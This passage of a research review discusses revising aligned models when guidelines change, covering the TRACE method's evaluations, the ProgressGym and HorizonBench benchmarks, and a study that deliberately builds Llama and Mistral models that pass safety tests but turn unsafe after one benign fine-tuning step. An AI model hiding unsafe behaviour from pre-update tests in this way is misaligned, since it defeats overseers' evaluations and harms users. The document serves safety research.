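Annotators read unlabelled responses from all three models and chose the one that best followed the new guidelines. They preferred TRACE to U2A in 81.8% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF and 85.3% on SynthValueBench, but preferred DPO-Gold to TRACE in 68.2% and 74.6%. Agreement between annotators was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The 81.8% is a win rate against U2A, the weaker baseline, though the 2026 project page wrongly describes it as the share of the gap to full relabelling that TRACE closes.

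The 2025 version also describes this evaluation inconsistently. It reports that TRACE started from a model trained on the new guidelines and moved it towards the old ones, but that annotators judged the responses by the new guidelines. This may be a notation error. If not, the win rates would favour whichever method changed the model least.

The models also took standard tests of ability and faced two kinds of attack. One hid a harmful request inside a piece of fiction, and the other told the model not to refuse. These are averages over the three models, with the ability scores from the PKU-SafeRLHF revision and the attack rates from both datasets:

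| Test | Before the revision | DPO-Gold | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6% | 32.1% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.6% | 70.5% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 81.4% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.4% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| Attacks that succeeded: fiction | – | 11.3% | 27.3% | 24.6% |
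| Attacks that succeeded: no refusals | – | 12.8% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

TRACE mostly preserved general ability, but it lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag here and 4.1 after the SynthValueBench revision. A bigger concern is that attacks that hid requests in fiction succeeded more than twice as often against TRACE as against DPO-Gold, so a model that follows the new guidelines on ordinary prompts may still violate them when attacked.

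GPT-4o also judged what share of the models' responses complied with the new guidelines. After training on 20,000 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, Llama reached 70.7% with TRACE and 52.2% with DPO that used the judge but not TRACE's sorting and weighting. TRACE reached 55.9% with only 5,000 pairs. Removing parts of the method from the Llama model shows what each contributes:

| Version | Complies with the new guidelines | MMLU |
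|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| Suppresses responses in every pair, without sorting | 58.1% | 70.2% |
| Gives all conflicts equal weight | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| No KL penalty on kept pairs | 71.5% | 64.1% |

Sorting mattered most for following the guidelines, while the penalty protected general knowledge and barely reduced compliance. But even the complete version broke the new guidelines in nearly 30% of its responses, which is a lot for a developer facing a new legal requirement.

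### When the judge has outdated values

TRACE replaces human relabelling with GPT-4o's judgment, so mistakes in that judgment become training data. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the judge's labels:

| Labels flipped | DPO-Gold | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

A model trained with TRACE when a fifth of the labels were wrong still followed the new guidelines more often than one trained with U2A on accurate labels. But scattered errors partly cancel out, whereas a judge with outdated values would make the same mistake on every pair about a subject. For example, the new SynthValueBench guidelines allow confrontational criticism but not hateful criticism. The judge has to rely on its own training to decide what counts as hateful, and if it learned an older standard, it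 will apply that standard throughout the data.

The evaluation could easily miss such an error because GPT-4o both sorts the pairs and scores compliance. In the published code, it also relabels the pairs for DPO-Gold, so the "gold standard" reflects GPT-4o's choices, and human relabelling might have produced a different model. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues similarly warn in *Targeting Misalignment* that reward models often fail to reflect the intended supervision because their data is noisy, biased or incomplete. The human comparisons are a better check, although the annotators compared responses and did not check GPT-4o's labels.

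A developer could have people label a small sample from each subject and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Testing the guidelines first would also help, because a single model's consistent verdicts would hide any disagreement among people about what a rule requires. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) studied how several annotators applied expert-written criteria to commercial documents and found that a few criteria caused most of the instability.

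### When the old data has no good answer

TRACE can only reverse a preference if the rejected response now complies, but the original annotators may have had several reasons for rejecting it. Suppose the rejected answer about headaches had recommended a remedy that doesn't work. It would still give information first, so a judge checking only the new rule could pass it, and TRACE would then train the model to recommend that remedy. The judge also gives only a yes or no verdict, so TRACE keeps a barely acceptable old answer even when a much better one is possible.

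When neither response complies, a correction written by another model gives training a clear target but brings in that model's mistakes and values. In the 2025 version, Sen Sharma and colleagues used such corrections without human review. The 2026 code offers them as a separate variant. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that corrections are practical because usually only a small share of the data needs them, but that share depends on how the guidelines change. If a developer had trained its model to refuse every question on a subject and now wanted it to help, most of the old pairs on that subject might have no usable response.

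Revised guidelines can also cover situations that never appeared in the old data. Sorting the existing pairs can't address these situations, so the developer would have to write new prompts and answers for them.

### When the written rule misses the change

TRACE starts only after someone revises the guidelines, so it can miss a gradual change in social norms. A model could keep calling people "handicapped" for years if the only relevant guideline is "be respectful". Running TRACE with the same wording would change nothing unless the judge applied a more current standard of respect than the model.

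Guidelines may also state a norm that only some people have adopted. *Reclaiming the Loop* (2026) argues that annotation practices already suppress meaningful disagreement in favour of artificial consensus. TRACE could make this worse, because one judge model decides every case. If developers recorded several people's verdicts on disputed pairs, they could see the disagreement and either leave those pairs out or allow more than one answer.

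### Why testing before an update is not enough

A developer might hope that a model which has passed thorough safety tests will stay safe through a small revision. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no test of its answers can guarantee this. They define a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden prompt-response pairs. A model is aligned if it produces none of them, and robustly aligned if it still produces none after one training step of any size on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$:

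$$\theta_+ = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;\mathcal{V})$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{V}$, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions and the new training data are harmless.

The proof relies on the fact that different parameters can produce identical answers. Take two tiny models that multiply an input $x$ by two numbers, $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. The first has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and the second has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return $x$ exactly, so no question can distinguish them. Now train each for one step on a single example, where the input is 1 and the correct answer is 0.5, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1:

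| Model | Answer to $x=1$ before | $w_1$ after | $w_2$ after | Answer to $x=1$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Second | 1 | 9.995 | −0.4 | −4.00 |

The first model moves slightly towards the correct answer, while the second goes far past it. Bakman and colleagues show that one can choose the parameters of a model with more of them so that the step produces a particular forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers a model can conceal this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

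They also built such models by training Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well at first but badly after one update on 32 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The altered Llama gave safe responses to 95.4% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test before the update, but only 8.5% afterwards. An unaltered Llama went from 97.5% to 97.3% after the same update.

Bakman and colleagues deliberately created this weakness and do not claim that it is common in ordinary training. The unaltered models remained stable, which suggests that a single harmless step is usually safe, although a full revision takes many steps. The theorem shows that tests before an update cannot guarantee how a model will behave afterward, but they can still provide useful evidence if the model was trained normally.

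This gives developers using TRACE another reason to repeat the tests on each revised model, including the tests for safety rules that the revision wasn't supposed to affect. A model that passes may still fail after the next revision. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification requires examining the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update.

One practical option is to test copies of the model after trial updates. These updates should use data like those planned for the real revision, because the effect on safety can depend heavily on the training data. The altered Llama still gave safe responses to 92.3% of the AdvBench requests after an update on mathematics problems, but to only 22.3% after an update on Dolly, another set of general instructions.

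## ProgressGym and HorizonBench: tests built around values and preferences that change

None of the training methods described so far was tested on preferences that changed over real time. TIL-HF, the benchmark for COPR, adds new tasks but leaves the old preferences correct, and survey-based tests require a model only to describe how opinion changed. Two other benchmarks are built around such changes. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers moral values over nine centuries, and *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) covers individual users' preferences over six months.

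### Historical models and their values

ProgressGym addresses the risk of value lock-in, in which AI systems entrench the values of the period that produced them. A model learns the moral blind spots of the people who train it and may then reinforce them in its users. A model trained in a society that accepted slavery, for example, might have made abolition harder. Qiu and colleagues propose that AI systems should learn how values change, and use history as the training data.

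ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022. For each century, the researchers continued pretraining two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. The resulting 18 models represent the people of each period. To teach the models to answer questions, the researchers then trained them on about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had classified as timeless and free of moral opinion. This filtering was a sensible precaution, since Bhatia and colleagues later found that ordinary instruction data can change the values a model expresses.

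To compare models, ProgressGym turns each one's values into a list of 19 numbers, using 5,104 multiple-choice questions. One asks whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the result or invent a family tragedy. Another asks whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. The list for a model $s$ is

$$\phi(s) = \sum_x m_s(x)\,L_x$$

where $m_s(x)$ is the probability that the model gives a particular answer to question $x$, averaged over several wordings. $L_x$ is a row of 19 zeros and ones that marks which dimensions the question concerns, such as honesty or loyalty to one's group.

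The benchmark then takes the cosine between two models' lists, which is 1 when the numbers are in the same proportions. Because none of the numbers can be negative, even models that disagree get fairly high cosines. If one model has 0.8 for honesty and 0.4 for loyalty, and another has the reverse, their cosine is still 0.8.

### Following, predicting and influencing values

All three tasks move forward one century at a time. At each step, the algorithm can question that century's historical model but doesn't see its parameters. In the experiments, the historical model chooses between two answers to each moral question, which produces a set of preference pairs. The algorithm trains an AI model on these pairs and can also use those from earlier centuries.

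PG-Follow tests whether the AI model tracks values as they change. Its score is the sum of the cosine similarities between the AI model and each century's historical model, with a maximum of 8.

PG-Predict gives the algorithm the same information but scores the AI model on its similarity to later centuries:

$$U = \sum_{n}\sum_{m}\max_{k\ge m}\cos\big(\phi(\hat s_k),\phi(\theta_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the AI model after step $n$, and $\hat s_k$ is the historical model of century $k$. For each century $m$, the formula takes the highest similarity from that century onward, so resemblance to a late century counts many times. If there were only three centuries, an AI model with similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, in order, would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. With the similarities in reverse order, it would score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4.

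An AI model that had the 21st-century model's values from the first step would therefore get a perfect score without predicting anything. This is a real weakness because Llama 3, the basis of all the historical models, was trained on text that describes how history turned out.

PG-Coevolve also simulates the AI model's influence on people. A copy of a historical model plays a human whose values can change. At each step, the benchmark fine-tunes this simulated human on answers from the next century's historical model, to represent the ordinary course of history, and then on answers from the AI model. The PG-Predict formula then scores the simulated human instead of the AI model. An AI model that kept repeating 13th-century values would slow the change in the simulated human's values and lower the score.

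In the formal definition of this task, the AI model learns from the human it has influenced, which is the loop that worried Carroll and colleagues. In the published pseudocode, however, the AI model learns from the original historical models. That version measures the AI's effect on the human but not the effect of learning from a human it has already changed.

### Results of the baselines

Qiu and colleagues tested two families of simple methods. Lifelong methods apply RLHF or DPO again in each century, starting either from the previous century's AI model or from the original one. Extrapolating methods estimate the labels of a future century and train on them.

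Write a historical model's choice as +1 for answer $A$ and −1 for answer $B$, and call the choice in century $n$ $\omega_n$. First-order extrapolation draws a straight line through the last two centuries and looks one century ahead. Second-order extrapolation fits a curve through the last three and looks two centuries ahead:

$$\tilde\omega_{n+1} = 2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}, \qquad \tilde\omega_{n+2} = 6\omega_n-8\omega_{n-1}+3\omega_{n-2}$$

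If the choice moved from $B$ to $A$, the line gives 3, and the AI model trains on three copies of the pair favouring $A$. The curve can behave strangely. If the choice was $A$ three centuries back and $B$ in the two since, it gives $-6+8+3=5$, so the AI model trains on five copies favouring $A$, the answer that had twice lost. (These formulas follow the paper's theorem. Its definition in the main text, read literally, describes a curve one degree lower.)

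These are the scores, all from the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Method | Starts each century from | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Previous AI model | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong | Original model | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation | Previous AI model | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation | Original model | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
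| Second-order extrapolation | Previous AI model | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Second-order extrapolation | Original model | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, extrapolation made the predictions slightly worse, and following the current century worked best even on PG-Predict. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation from the original model beat both lifelong methods. This advantage may come from greater stability, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, rather than better forecasts. Repeated training can break a model's ability to follow instructions, and ProgressGym scores a step as zero if the model therefore gives no usable answers.

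On PG-Coevolve, second-order extrapolation with DPO scored 39.0 and lifelong RLHF scored 38.6. The other two DPO methods scored about 36.6, and both attempts to extrapolate with RLHF broke the model. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

It is hard to tell how good any of the scores are. The best PG-Follow result works out to an average cosine of 0.88, but the results don't include an unchanging AI model for comparison, which might have scored nearly as well. Qiu and colleagues also give 45 as the maximum for PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve, although the printed formula would allow at least 64. The public *ProgressGym* collection includes the texts, the historical models and a leaderboard, so other researchers could run the missing comparison.

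### Whose values, and whether they improved

The benchmark relies on surviving texts to represent the values of their time. Most people in the earlier centuries left no writing, and few of those who did were servants or labourers. The collection is narrower still, since over 99.9% of the documents are in English, and the sizes Qiu and colleagues give imply that a single legal archive supplies more than two thirds of the text. They acknowledge the lack of cultural diversity and say they will work on it, though mixing cultures creates its own statistical problems.

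The mix of sources also changes from century to century. In the texts, religious content peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th. Qiu and colleagues connect the peak with the Reformation and the fall with the Enlightenment, but part of the fall could instead come from a shift in the collection from sermons to court records. They suggest reweighting the sources to reduce this kind of bias.

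A model trained on a century's text may not hold that century's values. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on any of the historical collection. Another modern model, Mistral 7B, also cleaned the documents, under instructions to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English. When Qiu and colleagues asked the 13th-century model about God and the King, it described what "many monarchies" believed, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval king's subject.

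Qiu and colleagues' own checks of their historical models gave mixed results. On questions about worldview, models from distant centuries generally differed more from each other than models from neighbouring centuries did. On moral foundations, the models were similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic morals have been stable, but the same result would appear if training had failed to change the models' moral views. They concede that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they trained a second set to improve on the first.

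The hardest premise to defend is that a trend in values is moral progress. PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve are presented as measures of progress and give more credit for similarity to later centuries, which amounts to assuming that later values are better. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' defense that ProgressGym is value-neutral because it makes no assumption about which direction progress takes. If later values were better, the growing approval of army rule in Bangladesh would count as progress, and a model that anticipated it would score higher than one that resisted it. PG-Follow avoids the problem because it is meant only to measure how closely a model tracks each period.

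Extrapolation can also only strengthen or weaken answers to questions already on the list, so it can't produce a moral idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues regard new concepts as a main driver of moral progress and suggest that AI systems might help by doing moral philosophy. None of the three tasks tests that ability.

### One user over six months

HorizonBench gives a model a long record of conversations and tests whether it can infer what the user wants now. The model receives no new training. Because the user decides what counts as a good answer, the benchmark doesn't need a theory of progress.

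Nobody can directly observe when a real person's preferences change, so Li and colleagues simulated 360 users. A program tracks each user's circumstances and preferences and links related ones, such as diet and choice of restaurant. When a life event occurs, the program changes several preferences and records the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 3 Flash each used these records to write the conversations for 120 users. The histories average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens.

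One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns, she wins a heritage award, and she decides to run for the city council. Her preference changes to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The five possible replies include a three-step plan, which is correct, and a story, which matches her original preference. The other three use styles she never asked for.

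Li and colleagues calibrated the simulation's rate of preference change with a survey of 160 people, who rated their preferences seven times over 13 weeks. Participants also named an upcoming event and six preferences related to it. For 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of those six ratings changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale within two weeks. Some of this change may be the ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in repeated answers. The sample is also unusual, since 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

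### Scores and outdated choices

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 4,245 questions, of which 59% concerned a preference that had changed. These are some of the results:

| Model | All questions | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% | 51.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2% | 38.4% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 23.9% | 25.7% |
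| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3% | 25.1% | 27.9% |

Every model did worse on changed preferences, but by only 2.7 points on average. Models also did badly when nothing had changed, so most of the difficulty comes from something other than the change in preferences.

Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing, probably because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They showed each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered incorrectly, which removed about 91% of candidates. The remaining questions tend to have a wrong answer that looks better than the right one, so a model that makes little use of the history will do worse than chance. When the filter required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by about 12 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%.

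The wrong answers include the original preference so that researchers can see whether a model is using outdated information. If errors were spread evenly across the four wrong answers, 25% would fall on the original preference. On average, 29.2% did, with a 95% interval from 26.9% to 31.4%.

Nearly all the excess came from histories written by o3, where the rate was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% for histories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier version of the paper gave the overall rate as more than a third, but the current figures support that only for o3's histories. Something in how o3 wrote the conversations or the replies may have made the old preference more attractive.

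Li and colleagues also rewrote o3's conversations so that users either stated their preferences clearly or only hinted at them. The rate of outdated choices rose from 38.2% to 49.7% with clear statements and to 58.8% with hints. Because it rose in both cases, the rewriting itself seems to have had an effect.

### Finding the change or understanding it

A model might choose the outdated reply because it never found the relevant conversation among months of others, or because it found the conversation and didn't see what had changed. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities with two newer models and 200 questions about changed preferences. The percentages here are shares of all answers:

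| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: outdated | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Reducing the text from about 117,000 tokens to 5,300 didn't help either model, so finding the right conversation was not the main problem. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place didn't change GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so part of Gemini 4 Argon's 11-point gain may not come from learning about the change.

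When given the full history, GPT-6 Astra chose the outdated reply in 41% of its errors, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 53%. These figures are much stronger evidence that models rely on old preferences than the 29.2% average for the 25 earlier models, but they come from a small sample chosen so that each history contained both the old preference and the event that changed it.

The models did worse when they answered from their own notes alone. They first wrote up to 400 words of notes about the user from the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any preference that changed and why. Using only these notes, GPT-6 Astra got 21.5% right and Gemini 4 Argon 42.0%.

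The low scores might also reflect unclear questions. To check this, Li and colleagues gave three annotators 60 questions, each with the old preference and the conversation about the life event, and asked which of five preferences the user now had. A majority chose the intended preference on 87% of the questions. On the 42 questions where all three annotators chose it, the 25 models still averaged 29.9% when given the full history.

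People can therefore usually infer the new preference, but the replies don't always express it clearly. When given one reply at a time and a list of five preferences, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon matched about 82% of replies to the intended preference. In the earlier version of the paper, the "correct" reply to Mei Ling Chen was a pep talk about the Liberty Bell that contained no steps. Flawed replies like this may help explain why GPT-6 Astra still missed half the questions when the user had stated the change outright.

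### What the two designs leave out

The benchmarks test different abilities:

| | ProgressGym | HorizonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes | A society, represented by historical models | One simulated user |
| How fast | One step per century | Over six months, after life events |
| How the AI model adapts | Training on each century's preferences | Reading past conversations in its prompt |
| Source of the data | Real texts, with preferences from models trained on them | Simulated conversations, with the rate of change calibrated on a survey |
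| What counts as success | Similarity to a historical model's values | The reply that fits the user's current preference |

A training method such as COPR could be tested on PG-Follow, where it would have to give up some earlier preferences to score well, but not on HorizonBench, which supplies no training data between conversations. A model could also track Mei Ling Chen's changing preferences perfectly while its own moral values stayed decades out of date.

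Several other tests resemble HorizonBench. PersonaMem-v2 also found lower accuracy on changing preferences than on stable ones. Memora lowers a model's score for relying on obsolete memories, and STALE tests whether a model can detect that a later remark has invalidated an earlier one. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues' main addition is to include the exact earlier preference as an answer option, so that they can count how often a model chooses it. ProgressGym has no equivalent option. Its cosine measure can show that a model is far from the current century's values, but not whether the model kept an old value or was damaged by training.

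Neither benchmark tests a deployed model that its developer updates on dated preferences from real people. The survey behind HorizonBench comes closest, because it has repeated, dated ratings from the same 160 people. But those ratings are about things such as food, work and company, not a model's replies, and they cover only three months. For a direct test, researchers could ask a group of users to judge replies to the same prompts every few months, update a model after each round, and test it on the next round's judgments.
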